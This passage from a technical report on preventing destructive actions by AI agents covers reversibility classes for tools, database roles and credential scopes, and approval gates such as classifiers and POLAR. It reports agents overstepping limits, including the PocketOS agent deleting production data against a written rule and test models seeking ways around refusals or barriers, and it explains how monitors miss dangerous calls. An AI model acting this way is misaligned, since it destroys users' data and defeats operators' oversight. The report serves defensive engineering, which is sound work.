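| R0 | No effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely |
| R1 | Restorable | The call meets all three conditions for exact restoration | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
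| R4 | Irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act without authorisation |

A tool is R1 if it meets the three requirements for exact restoration: a full record, the authority to restore it and no outside observers. Suppose the booking company's agent had archived the 40 customers instead of deleting them. For the archiving tool to be R1, the archive would have to keep each customer's identifier and links to bookings as well as the name and phone number, and the agent's own account would need permission to restore from it. If only a database administrator could do that, the tool would be R3, even though the data would be just as safe.

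The third condition is harder to apply because some changes automatically notify outsiders. In their specification, Waghmare and Sufi disregard incidental notifications and consider only whether the change itself can be recovered. For example, if archiving a customer automatically sends that customer a goodbye message, the message doesn't rule out R1. They acknowledge that someone who counted every possible notification would assign higher classes.

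Waghmare and Sufi are stricter about messages that an agent means to send. They class delivering content to an outsider as R4 even if the agent can delete its own copy, because a disclosure can't be recalled. Zhai and colleagues class the same kind of email as compensable, because a correction can follow it. The better class depends on the email. A correction repairs nearly all the harm from a wrong departure time, but does almost nothing for a customer whose passport number went to a stranger. Waghmare and Sufi's rule covers the worse case, but it also classes every routine booking confirmation as irreversible. A company could still authorise its agent to send those confirmations.

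The scheme takes a call's arguments into account without relying on the server. Each tool has a written record that sets a base class for the worst the tool can do and lists rules that lower the class for particular arguments. A rule for `manage_files` might lower the class to R0 when the action is exactly "read". Software on the operator's side checks each call against the record and applies the first rule that fits. Any call it doesn't recognise counts as R4. This differs from `tools/resolve`, where the server would make this assessment, and from systems such as POLAR, which search for a way to reverse a call when the agent proposes it.

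Waghmare and Sufi advise writing these rules to check for a narrow form known to be safe, rather than for the absence of dangerous words. A database command that begins with SELECT looks like a read, but it can call a function that changes data.

An operator can also lower a call's class by saving the earlier state. A file overwrite that would normally be R4 can become R1 if the system copies the file first and confirms the copy before the call runs. If the copy fails, the call goes back to R4. The classifier checks only for the confirmation. Other software makes the copy, and if it confirms a copy it never made, the label will be wrong.

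### A registry of 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, using AI to help draft and check the labels. They labeled 333 tools R0 (no effect) and 115 R4 (irreversible). By these draft labels, more than half of the 203 tools that have any effect are irreversible. Two comparisons give some idea of how reliable the labels are. Sufi reviewed a sample of the tools with the help of an AI system, and Waghmare and Sufi also converted the servers' own MCP hints into their classes for comparison.

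| Draft class | Tools in the registry | Reviewer chose the same class | Hints gave the same class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R0 | 333 | 28 of 34 | 280 of 303 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 of 31 | 7 of 28 |
| R2 | 18 | 5 of 16 | 0 of 13 |
| R3 | 39 | 11 of 33 | 3 of 39 |
| R4 | 115 | 30 of 34 | 73 of 98 |
| Total | 536 | 75 of 148 | 363 of 481 |

Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148, leaving two unrated for lack of evidence. Of the 148 ratings, 75 (51%) matched the draft, 67 were higher and 6 were lower, so when Sufi disagreed, it was usually because the draft seemed too optimistic about recovery.

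The 51% figure probably understates the match rate for the whole registry, because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool but only about a tenth of the R0 tools. Weighting each class by its share of the registry raises the rate to roughly 74%, but most of those matches are read-only tools, which are the easiest to label.

Neither percentage measures accuracy. Sufi, a coauthor of the scheme, approved an AI system's suggestions in batches for 139 of the 148 ratings. A review like this could easily produce too much agreement, since AI helped with both sets of labels, and it could also introduce new errors. For example, the AI system suggested R0 for a browser tool called `browser_find` and missed an option that makes the tool write its output to a file. Waghmare and Sufi had planned to have three people rate the tools so that they could measure agreement, but this did not happen.

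The registry classes 31 tools as restorable (R1), but the reviewer kept only one of them in that class and moved 15 to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4. Under the suggested rules, an agent could use all 31 without asking if it followed the registry's labels, but would have to ask about 30 of them after the review. Waghmare and Sufi trace the disagreements partly to different assumptions about who can carry out a recovery and whether outsiders might see the change.

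If the reviewer's stricter reading is right, hardly any of these tools can be exactly undone as supplied. An operator who wants to be able to reverse an agent's changes would have to add saved copies and a way to restore them. If the draft is right, the definition of R1 is still too loose for two careful readings of it to agree. Either way, an operator shouldn't let an agent use a tool freely just because the draft labels it R1.

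### How much the MCP hints leave out

To compare the hints with the registry, Waghmare and Sufi converted each tool's hints into one of the registry's R labels. A tool with a read-only hint gets R0. Any other tool gets R4 if it reaches the outside world. If it doesn't, it gets R3 if it is destructive and R1 if it is not. Missing hints take MCP's cautious defaults, so a tool with no hints gets R4. No combination of hints gives R2, because MCP has no way to express compensation.

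At the booking company, the rule would give R4 to the email tool and R3 to the purge tool, although nobody can recover a purged customer. The hints record that the purge is destructive but not whether a backup exists. The archive tool would get R1 or R3, depending on how its author read the word "additive".

Waghmare and Sufi found usable hints for 481 of the 536 tools. The class based on the hints differed from the registry's class for 118 of these, about a quarter. It was higher in 85 cases and lower in 33.

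The hints matched the registry for 75% of tools overall, but the rate was 92% for tools the registry considers read-only and only 47% (83 of 178) for tools with some effect. The hints are therefore fairly good for separating reading from everything else, which is what an operator needs to set up a read-only agent, but much less useful for deciding which changes an agent may make unsupervised.

Many of the differences have no practical effect if an operator treats R3 and R4 alike. If the client asks for approval for tools labelled R2 or higher, the difference matters for 61 tools, about one in eight. For 41 of these, the hints would trigger a prompt where the registry would not, which would be a nuisance. These 41 include 22 tools that the registry labels R0 and the hints label R4, in many cases probably because an author left out `readOnlyHint`.

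For the other 20 tools, the hints would let a call through where the registry would require approval, which is the more dangerous error. Ten of them have a read-only hint from their server and an R4 label in the registry. For each of these ten, either the server's author or the registry must be wrong, and the comparison can't show which. An operator could inspect all 20 tools by hand before allowing them to run without approval.

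Waghmare and Sufi checked 738 times whether the registry software assigned the class its rules called for, and it did every time. This is a weak test because the expected answers came from the same rules. It shows that the software follows the rules, but doesn't test whether the rules are right.

A better way to test a label is to carry out the action and then try to undo it. The registry gives R1 to `git_commit`, which saves a version of a project in Git, because a soft reset is supposed to undo it. In Waghmare and Sufi's recovery experiments, the soft reset worked after an ordinary commit. When the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the reset brought back the files but not Git's record that a merge was in progress. Running the undo therefore showed that the R1 label needs a condition nobody had written down.

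## Enforcing the split with credentials, database roles and tool lists

A label such as `destructiveHint` describes a tool but can't refuse a call. An operator can enforce the split between reading, changing and deleting at four points on the path from the model to the data:

1. the list of tools that the model sees
2. a read-only mode in the server that runs those tools
3. the scope of the credential that the server presents
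4. the permissions in the database, file system or cloud account itself

Controls further down this list are harder to get around. An agent with no delete tool may still be able to delete data with another tool. But the database checks permissions on every command it receives, whichever tool sent it.

### Tool lists and read-only servers

The simplest restriction is to leave tools out of the server's reply to `tools/list`. GitHub's MCP server offers several ways to do this (GitHub, 2026). An operator can switch on whole groups of tools, such as the group for issues, or name single tools, an option announced in December 2025 (GitHub, 2025). If the operator misspells a tool's name, the server won't start, so a typo can't leave the agent with the wrong tools unnoticed.

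The server also has a read-only mode, which removes every tool that writes, even one the operator has asked for by name. Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026) quotes GitHub's guide, which describes the mode as "a strict security filter". By March 2026, 17% of users had switched it on. Many of the others presumably want their agents to write, so the figure doesn't show how many people left it off by oversight.

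GitHub's filter restricts the server's tools but not its token. According to the README, the tool that looks up automated jobs and the tool that starts them both need a token with the `repo` scope. An operator who only wants the agent to look at jobs therefore gives the server a token that can also start them. The read-only server won't use the token that way, but another program that gets hold of it could.

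GitHub's newer fine-grained tokens can grant read permission without write permission. With these tokens, the server may list some tools that the token can't use, which is harmless because calls to those tools fail. The dangerous mismatch is when the token allows a tool that the list hides.

A tool list can't separate reads from writes and deletes when one tool does all three. Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, has an MCP server with a tool called `execute_sql`, which runs whatever SQL the model writes. SELECT and DELETE statements both go through this tool, so the list can only allow both or neither. The same is true of reading and deleting files with a shell tool, which runs any command on a computer.

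Supabase's read-only mode therefore enforces the limit in the database. If the operator adds `read_only=true` to the server's address, the server runs every query as a PostgreSQL user that can only read, so the database rejects any DELETE. The operator can also confine the server to one project and switch off groups of tools. Supabase still advises against connecting the server to production data, and recommends read-only mode for anyone who must. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, notes that the mode also closes one route for leaking data, though connecting an agent to a database remains risky.

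The credential can still grant more access than the mode allows. For some clients, the operator must register an application by hand through OAuth, a standard that lets an application act for users without their passwords. Supabase tells these operators to grant write access to every available scope, because its server does not yet support narrower scopes.

Railway's MCP server avoids leaving tokens on disk. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects the client can access, and the server uses short-lived tokens. Abdelwahab writes that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That can only be true of calls that pass through the server, and the PocketOS agent sent its request directly to Railway's API.

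### Where a token works and what it can do there

Railway's API has four access scopes. The table combines Abdelwahab's list with the advice in Railway's guide to locking down a production project.

| Scope | Where it works | Suggested use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account | Everything the user can access, in every workspace | Personal scripts on the user's own machine |
| Workspace | One workspace | A team's shared automation |
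| Project | One environment in one project | Deploying a single service |
| OAuth | Whatever the user agreed to | Outside applications acting for the user |

The account, workspace and project scopes limit where a token works, but not which operations it can run there. At PocketOS, a project token for staging should not have worked on a production volume, but one for production would presumably have let the agent delete the volume, as the token it used did. Only OAuth has permissions for particular kinds of action.

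Railway does separate reading, changing and deleting for people. A project member with the Viewer role can only read. An Editor can deploy software and change settings but can't delete a service or the project, while an Owner can also delete them. An agent's operator would often want a token with an Editor's limits, but the guide doesn't list one.

The guide's advice to keep account tokens on a developer's own computer also addresses only outside dangers, such as a leak from a shared build system. A coding agent works on that computer and reads its files, so the advice puts the broadest token where an agent is most likely to find it. According to Abdelwahab, the token at PocketOS was an account token.

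### Three roles for the duplicate-customer job

A database can have a separate privilege for each operation. PostgreSQL has them for SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE and TRUNCATE, which empties a table. According to the PostgreSQL manual page for *GRANT*, the command that gives out privileges, an administrator can limit SELECT, INSERT and UPDATE to named columns but can grant DELETE and TRUNCATE only on a whole table.

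Suppose the booking company adds a column called `archived_at` to its customer table, which stays empty for active customers. It also adds a table called `merges`, which pairs each duplicate with the row that stays. An administrator then creates three roles:

```sql
CREATE ROLE agent_read LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON customers, bookings TO agent_read;

CREATE ROLE agent_edit LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON customers, bookings, merges TO agent_edit;
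GRANT UPDATE (phone, email, archived_at) ON customers TO agent_edit;
GRANT INSERT (duplicate_id, kept_id) ON merges TO agent_edit;

CREATE ROLE purger LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT, DELETE ON customers TO purger;
```

These lines don't need to mention the payments table. Crunchy Data's *5.8. Privileges*, a copy of a chapter of the PostgreSQL manual, explains that only the owner of a new table or a superuser can use the table until someone grants access. If the administrator forgets a grant, the agent gets an error message, which is the outcome Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

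| Command | agent_read | agent_edit | purger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read a customer's row | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Change a customer's phone number | Refused | Runs | Refused |
| Change a customer's name | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Add a pair to `merges` | Refused | Runs | Refused |
| Delete a customer's row | Refused | Refused | Runs |
| Drop the customer table | Refused | Refused | Refused |

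The last row of the table holds only if none of the three roles owns the customer table. The copy of the PostgreSQL manual at begriffs open source states that the right to drop a table belongs to its owner and cannot be granted separately, although members of the owning role also have it. Software that creates its own tables owns them, so a company that lends the agent its booking software's login also gives it the power to drop those tables.

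With these roles in place, the job goes differently:

1. The agent connects as `agent_read`, compares the 10,000 rows and picks 40 to remove.
2. It connects as `agent_edit` and tries to delete them. PostgreSQL answers "permission denied for table customers", and all 40 rows stay.
3. For each pair, the agent copies any missing phone number to the row that stays, adds the pair to `merges` and fills in `archived_at` on the other row.
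4. The booking software hides archived customers and uses `merges` to show their bookings under the row that stays.

The agent has still picked the wrong 3 customers, and the company may not notice until one of them calls. But their rows, identifiers and bookings still exist, so an employee with the right access can restore them.

`agent_edit` can't change the bookings table because an update can erase information without deleting any rows. If the agent moved the father's bookings to the son's row, nothing in the table would show which bookings had been the father's.

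The agent never holds the `purger` credential. The administrator also has to make sure `agent_edit` is not a member of `purger`, because a member can switch to that role with one command. If the database is set to delete bookings along with their customer, PostgreSQL will delete them when `purger` deletes a customer, even though `purger` has no permission on the bookings table.

### Damage without a DELETE permission

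Withholding DELETE leaves the agent with other ways to destroy data. `agent_edit` may run this command, in which the model has forgotten to say which customer it means:

```sql
UPDATE customers SET phone = NULL;
```

It blanks 10,000 phone numbers. The grant restricts which columns the agent can change, but not how many rows.

The administrator could reduce the damage by granting UPDATE on `archived_at` alone. The worst UPDATE command would then archive every customer. An employee could reverse this by clearing the column, but that would also restore customers the company had already archived, because the command would have overwritten their original dates.

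Another option is to take away the UPDATE permission and give the agent a function, `archive_customer`, that archives one customer and refuses if that customer has a trip coming up. A PostgreSQL function normally runs with the permissions of whoever calls it. A function marked SECURITY DEFINER runs with its owner's permissions instead, so the agent could archive customers without any right to update the table. CYBERTEC (2019), a PostgreSQL consultancy, calls such functions "a powerful, but dangerous tool". One danger is that a query can call them:

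```sql
SELECT archive_customer(id) FROM customers;
```

This command tries to archive every customer in the table, although it begins with SELECT.

Even `agent_read` could write this way. By default, PostgreSQL lets every role call a new function, so a role with only SELECT can change data through any SECURITY DEFINER function that changes data. PostgreSQL's labels for functions that don't modify the database offer no protection. The documentation for PostgREST, which puts a web interface in front of PostgreSQL, warns that PostgreSQL accepts these labels on functions that do modify the database.

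In a read-only transaction, PostgreSQL does stop these functions from changing ordinary tables. In a test published on PGXN, a site for PostgreSQL extensions, a SELECT called a function to insert a row while the database server was set to read-only, and PostgreSQL rejected the insertion.

But an agent that writes its own SQL may be able to leave read-only mode. PostgreSQL has a setting that makes transactions read-only by default, but postgresqlco.nf's *default_transaction_read_only* calls it "not really a security setting", since anyone can switch it off for their own session. If a tool server relies on this setting alone, the agent can end read-only mode with one command. The agent can also end it if the server starts a read-only transaction but accepts several commands at once, because the first can close the transaction.

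Restricting permissions is more reliable than depending on the read-only setting. CYBERTEC's *Abusing SECURITY DEFINER functions in PostgreSQL* advises administrators to revoke the public right to call these functions and grant it only to the roles that need it. If the agent's role also has no write permission of its own, the agent still can't write after switching off the read-only setting. The setting remains useful for preventing accidental writes.

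### Shell access and credentials on disk

File permissions are coarser than database permissions. On Linux, an account that can write to a folder can normally create, rename and delete files in it, even files whose contents it can't change. An account that can write to a file but not to its folder can't delete the file, but can still empty it. An operator can therefore make files read-only for an agent fairly easily, but can't cleanly let it change files without also letting it destroy their contents.

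An agent with a shell can also search for credentials. GitHub's README recommends keeping the server's token in a settings file that only the file's owner can read. This stops other users of the computer from reading the token, but it doesn't stop an agent whose shell runs under the owner's account, as a coding agent's often does. Such an agent could read the token that its own read-only server uses and send GitHub a write request directly, bypassing both the tool list and the read-only mode.

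The operator can prevent this by running the agent under a separate account on the computer, or in an isolated environment that holds none of the user's tokens. Railway's guide also suggests sealing secrets stored on its platform. Railway still passes a sealed secret to the running software, but nobody can read it back through the dashboard or the API. An agent with a valid Railway token could still change a sealed database password but couldn't retrieve it from Railway.

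### What official guidance asks for

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Six government agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, including the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), wrote the guidance together and published it on 1 May 2026, according to CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency.

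One of its scenarios shows how write access can allow deletion. An organisation gives an agent broad write access to its computers' files so that it can install security updates. An employee outside the IT department asks the agent to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, because its access for updates also covers them.

Several of the recommendations concern the split directly:

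- Limit each permission to exact resources, operations and periods of time.
- Separate the agent that reads from the agent that acts, and set clear boundaries between them. The guidance calls these roles "Reader" and "Actuator".
- Check permissions at every request, since a permission granted at start-up may no longer be right an hour later.
- Forbid agents to change their own privileges, and give them no write access to logs.

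OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, asks operators to limit what an agent's tool can do through the database permissions of the identity the tool connects with. For example, *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a shopping agent that may need to read the products table to make recommendations, but needs no access to other tables and no right to insert, update or delete records. It lists as a common mistake giving a tool meant for reading an identity that can also write and delete.

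Excessive agency was sixth in OWASP's 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models. It is third in the 2026 list, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. OWASP's separate list for agents introduces a principle of "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. An agent with the right permissions under least privilege could still break this principle by using them without asking when it should have.

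The joint guidance and OWASP's advice closely match the failures in the published cases. But the agencies give no measurements of how much loss each step prevents, so an operator can't use their guidance to decide which step to take first.

### Access that widens for one task and then expires

One objection is that a read-only agent can't do the job. The booking company's manager wanted the duplicates deleted, and a read-only agent can only list them.

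Listing the duplicates was most of the work, though, because it meant comparing 10,000 customers. An employee could then remove them with one command. For jobs with more changes than an employee could handle, the operator can start the agent with read access and add other permissions when the task calls for them. The joint guidance recommends widening an agent's access in phases over months, as the organisation learns how the agent behaves. Within a job, it recommends granting extra rights only for the step that needs them, through credentials that expire when the job is complete.

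Ugochukwu (2026), in *Designing Safe Agent Permissions*, works through an example in which a customer wants to cancel an order and get a refund:

1. The agent asks a policy engine, a separate program that decides on permissions, whether it may cancel this order. The engine checks that the order hasn't shipped.
2. If the answer is yes, the agent receives a token that allows this cancellation and nothing else.
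3. After the cancellation, the agent asks again about the refund. Below a threshold, such as $50, it gets a second token for that payment. Above the threshold, the request waits for a person.

The agent never holds a general permission to cancel orders or pay out money. Ugochukwu proposes this design but reports no trial of it.

The booking company could do something similar with its database. The agent has `agent_read` all the time and uses it to produce its 40 pairs. A separate program, which the agent can't control, then creates a login for this one job. The login has the rights of `agent_edit` and a password that expires after 15 minutes.

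Because the agent has already finished reading, the permission can be much narrower than any the administrator could have written beforehand. PostgreSQL can restrict a role to particular rows, so the program can limit the new login to the customers in the 40 pairs. If the agent then runs an update without specifying a customer, it blanks at most 80 phone numbers instead of 10,000. The limit doesn't protect the 3 wrongly chosen customers, because it comes from the agent's own list.

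PostgreSQL checks the password only when the agent logs in, so a connection can stay open after the password expires. But it checks table permissions at each command, so the program can cut off an open connection's access by revoking the login's rights when the job ends.

An expiry date mainly protects against a credential being used after the job is over. Ugochukwu points out that an agent can't stumble on a working credential three months later if the credential lasted only minutes. Expiry gives much less protection during the job. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and a 15-minute credential lasts a hundred times as long, so until it expires, only narrow permissions limit the damage.

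The program that issues these logins must be able to create roles and grant rights on the tables, so its credential is at least as dangerous as `purger`. The company has to protect it from the agent just as strictly.

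## Stopping a destructive call before it runs

Even a narrow credential allows some wrong calls, such as the ones that archive the booking company's 3 wrongly chosen customers. To catch these mistakes, each call has to be checked before it runs. The model can do this itself if its training and instructions lead it to hold back. Otherwise an approval gate, a check outside the model, can hold the call until a person or an automatic rule allows it.

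### How often trained models still destroy data

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, gives a separate rate for destructive actions. OpenAI had its models work in realistic office software, such as email, messaging and project management. It deliberately gave them tasks with ambiguous instructions and resources that were easy to confuse, but left a safe way to finish each one. It tested each model with and without a confirmation policy, written instructions on when to pause and get the user's approval.

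| Model | Destructive actions, no policy | Destructive actions, with policy | All unwanted outcomes, no policy | All unwanted outcomes, with policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.4% | 0.0% | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.4% | 0.0% | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.9% | 0.0% | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The written policy eliminated destructive actions in the three older models, so instructions help, but they don't always work. The agent at PocketOS broke a written rule against running destructive commands that no one had requested.

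How much a rate of 0.0% shows also depends on the number of runs, which the table doesn't give. If a test of *n* runs has no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. A thousand clean runs would be compatible with a rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 destructive actions in a million similar tasks. OpenAI warns that seeing no failures in its tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

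Another of OpenAI's tests is closer to what happened at PocketOS. It begins just after the agent has run into a barrier it is supposed to respect, such as an access-denied error. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off its other safeguards. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs. GPT-6 Astra, which destroyed nothing in the office test, did so in 19%.

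Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes two tests of destructive behaviour. One uses a simulated backend, and the other has the model take over at points in past Claude Code sessions. According to *Overview*, a wiki about the card, destructive actions fell to 0.8%, from 25% two generations earlier. The 0.8% can't be directly compared with OpenAI's 0.0%, because each company chose its own difficult tasks.

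Scores can differ widely even for one model. OpenAI's earlier card for GPT-5.6 has a section on accidental data destruction, and Tabbit's summary of it gives Sol a score of 0.44 and Terra 0.37. That score combines avoiding destruction with doing the work correctly, so it doesn't measure how often either model destroyed data.

New models aren't always safer than old ones, either. NeuralTrust, an AI security company, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took more "severity 3" actions than GPT-5.5 when OpenAI simulated its own staff's coding work. These actions include deleting cloud data without approval. GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer flags than Sol at that severity or above. An operator who relies on a model's training has to recheck the model's behavior after every upgrade.

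### Permission modes in coding agents

Coding agents let the user choose how much to approve. These are the main modes in Anthropic's Claude Code and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

| Mode | What runs without a check | Who or what decides the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, manual approval | Reading and searching | The user |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Reading, searching and edits inside the project folder | A classifier |
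| Claude Code, `bypassPermissions` | Everything | Nobody |
| Codex, Auto-review | Commands inside a sandbox, an isolated area | A second model |
| Codex, Full Access | Everything | Nobody |

Users can also write rules that always allow certain commands. Claude Code has its own sandbox, which is safer than prompts but takes work to maintain because each new capability needs configuring. In plan mode, the agent presents a plan and waits for approval before starting.

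Auto mode is Claude Code's newest mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it in March as an alternative to skipping permissions altogether. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers, largely because of what the company had learned about how people answer permission prompts.

### How people answer approval prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had earlier put the figure at 93%. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which shows that people push back more often when they can see what the agent is trying to do. The gap doesn't measure attention to danger, though,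 because users may reject a plan when they would prefer a different approach.

Many users avoid the prompts. Sixty-two percent have used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the bypass mode on. About half of active command-line users have written a rule that allows some shell commands. Many of those rules allow any Python program, which in practice allows almost anything.

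Anthropic tested attention to permission prompts in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment and didn't know what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

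The testers had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs, and a developer looking after a live database might read more carefully. Anthropic also had a product to promote. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline within sessions, since the testers had equally little to lose at the beginning. An operator who adds prompts for minor actions may therefore be making people read the important ones less carefully.

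Reading a prompt carefully isn't enough if it lacks the facts needed to judge the call. At the booking company, a prompt might show one database command and 40 customer numbers. A manager who read all of it still couldn't tell that three of the numbers belonged to separate people. Reviewing the changes on a copy of the data would give the manager more information.

### A classifier in place of the person

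Auto mode replaces most prompts with a second model that judges the agent's calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. Reads and searches run at once, as do commands that the user has specifically allowed. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one allowing any Python program.
2. Edits inside the project folder also run at once, because the user can review them through version control.
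3. Every other call goes to the classifier. Its first stage answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If the first stage blocks the call, a second stage reasons through the same information and makes the final decision.
5. If the second stage also blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

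The second step has a weakness because Git can restore only what the developer has committed. An agent that overwrites a morning's uncommitted work may destroy it without any check.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. These are withheld because an explanation might lead the classifier to treat a deletion as safe, and a tool's result might contain an attacker's instructions. But without them, the classifier often can't determine where the agent got a name or number.

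Anthropic found that adding a second stage reduced the share of harmless calls blocked but let more dangerous calls through. On 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, the share of harmless calls blocked fell from 8.5% after the first stage to 0.4% after both. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the share of dangerous calls that got through rose from 6.6% after the first stage to 17% after both.

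In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, one user wrote "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier took this as consent to overwrite the project's shared history. The booking company's manager gave much clearer consent by asking for duplicates to be removed. A classifier would probably let the agent delete all 40 customers, since neither the request nor the command shows that 3 of them aren't duplicates.

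In the experiment with the testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped 6 that it had allowed. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had already flagged, and counted those with serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. It appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People who choose auto mode may do different work, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

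Anthropic's staff also use auto mode. In one long session, an agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

Blocking a command is of little use if the agent finds another way to do the same thing. OpenAI tested whether agents would try this by starting them just after Codex's Auto-review had refused a command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never tried to.

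OpenAI also runs a broader monitor over Astra's reasoning and actions. It can pause or end an agent's work when it detects destructive changes that the user didn't request, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). The monitor could stop a long series of deletions partway through. At PocketOS, where a single request deleted everything, such a monitor would have helped only if it had acted before the request reached Railway.

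### POLAR: no undo, no action

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that checks whether anyone could undo a call, instead of guessing what the user meant, as a classifier must. The system relies on a table that a person writes in advance for each set of tools. The table records how to reverse each tool's effect, and each entry leads to a score between 0 and 1.

| What the table records about a tool | Score |
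| --- | --- |
| Another tool exactly reverses it | *w* |
| It can be reversed while a stated condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for it at some loss | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| It uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| It has an effect outside the system, such as an email | 0 |

Here *w* is the table author's confidence in the entry, and the loss is a number for what the compensation fails to restore, such as a cancellation fee. When the agent proposes one or more calls that would change something, POLAR does the following:

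1. It rebuilds the current state from the database and the calls that have already run.
2. It starts from the last proposed call and works backwards, looking up an undo for each one. This is the order in which someone would have to undo them.
3. If a call has no usable undo, the search fails and POLAR reports which call was responsible.
4. Otherwise, POLAR scores each undo step and gives the whole sequence the lowest of those scores.
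5. If the search failed or the score is below 0.80, POLAR vetoes the calls and replaces the agent's message with a refusal.

Suppose the booking company's agent wants to archive a duplicate customer, correct a phone number and cancel a duplicate booking. The first two steps might score 1.00 and 0.99. If the cancellation carries a 10% fee and the table's author is 95% confident in the entry, the third step scores 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855. This is the lowest of the three scores, and it is high enough for all three calls to run. With a 20% fee, the third step would score 0.76 and POLAR would veto all three calls.

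Taking the lowest score prevents safe steps from offsetting a dangerous one. Nine reversible calls that each score 1 and one purge that scores 0 would average 0.90, but their lowest score is 0.

POLAR never runs the undo steps or simulates the full state that the calls would leave behind, so a wrong entry in the table can lead it to approve a call that nobody can reverse.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They attempted 150 runs for each combination of model and domain, with and without POLAR, and averaged the task scores, which range from 0 to 1.

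| Model | Airline score without POLAR | Change, airline | Change, retail | Change, telecom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron 9B | 0.277 | +0.110 | −0.033 | −0.053 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.291 | +0.182 | +0.029 | +0.053 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.351 | +0.111 | −0.100 | +0.038 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.370 | +0.109 | −0.026 | 0.000 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.527 | −0.073 | −0.242 | +0.020 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.660 | −0.119 | −0.209 | −0.060 |

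Scores improved in 8 of the 18 combinations. Four of the six models did better on airline tasks, while five did worse on retail tasks, and the two strongest models lost the most. In a comparison limited to matching runs that finished without errors, Gemini Flash-Lite's airline gain shrank to 0.067, which could be due to chance.

The retail losses probably occurred because POLAR blocked actions that customers wanted. The tools it blocked most often there handle returns and exchanges, which the table lists as having outside effects. A customer who asks to return a pair of shoes wants the return to go through and doesn't need it to be reversible.

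Even the airline gains may have little to do with searching for a way to undo changes. In a test with Qwen3 8B, Kang and colleagues let POLAR use only exact inverses. The airline table contains none, so POLAR blocked nearly every change. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. A weak agent presumably makes so many wrong changes that it scores better when it can make hardly any.

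These results don't measure how much harm POLAR prevented, because nobody labelled each of the 1,745 blocked calls as harmful or harmless. The models tested are also far weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, and the pattern in the table gives little reason to expect those stronger models to score better with POLAR.

### Simple rules on recorded runs

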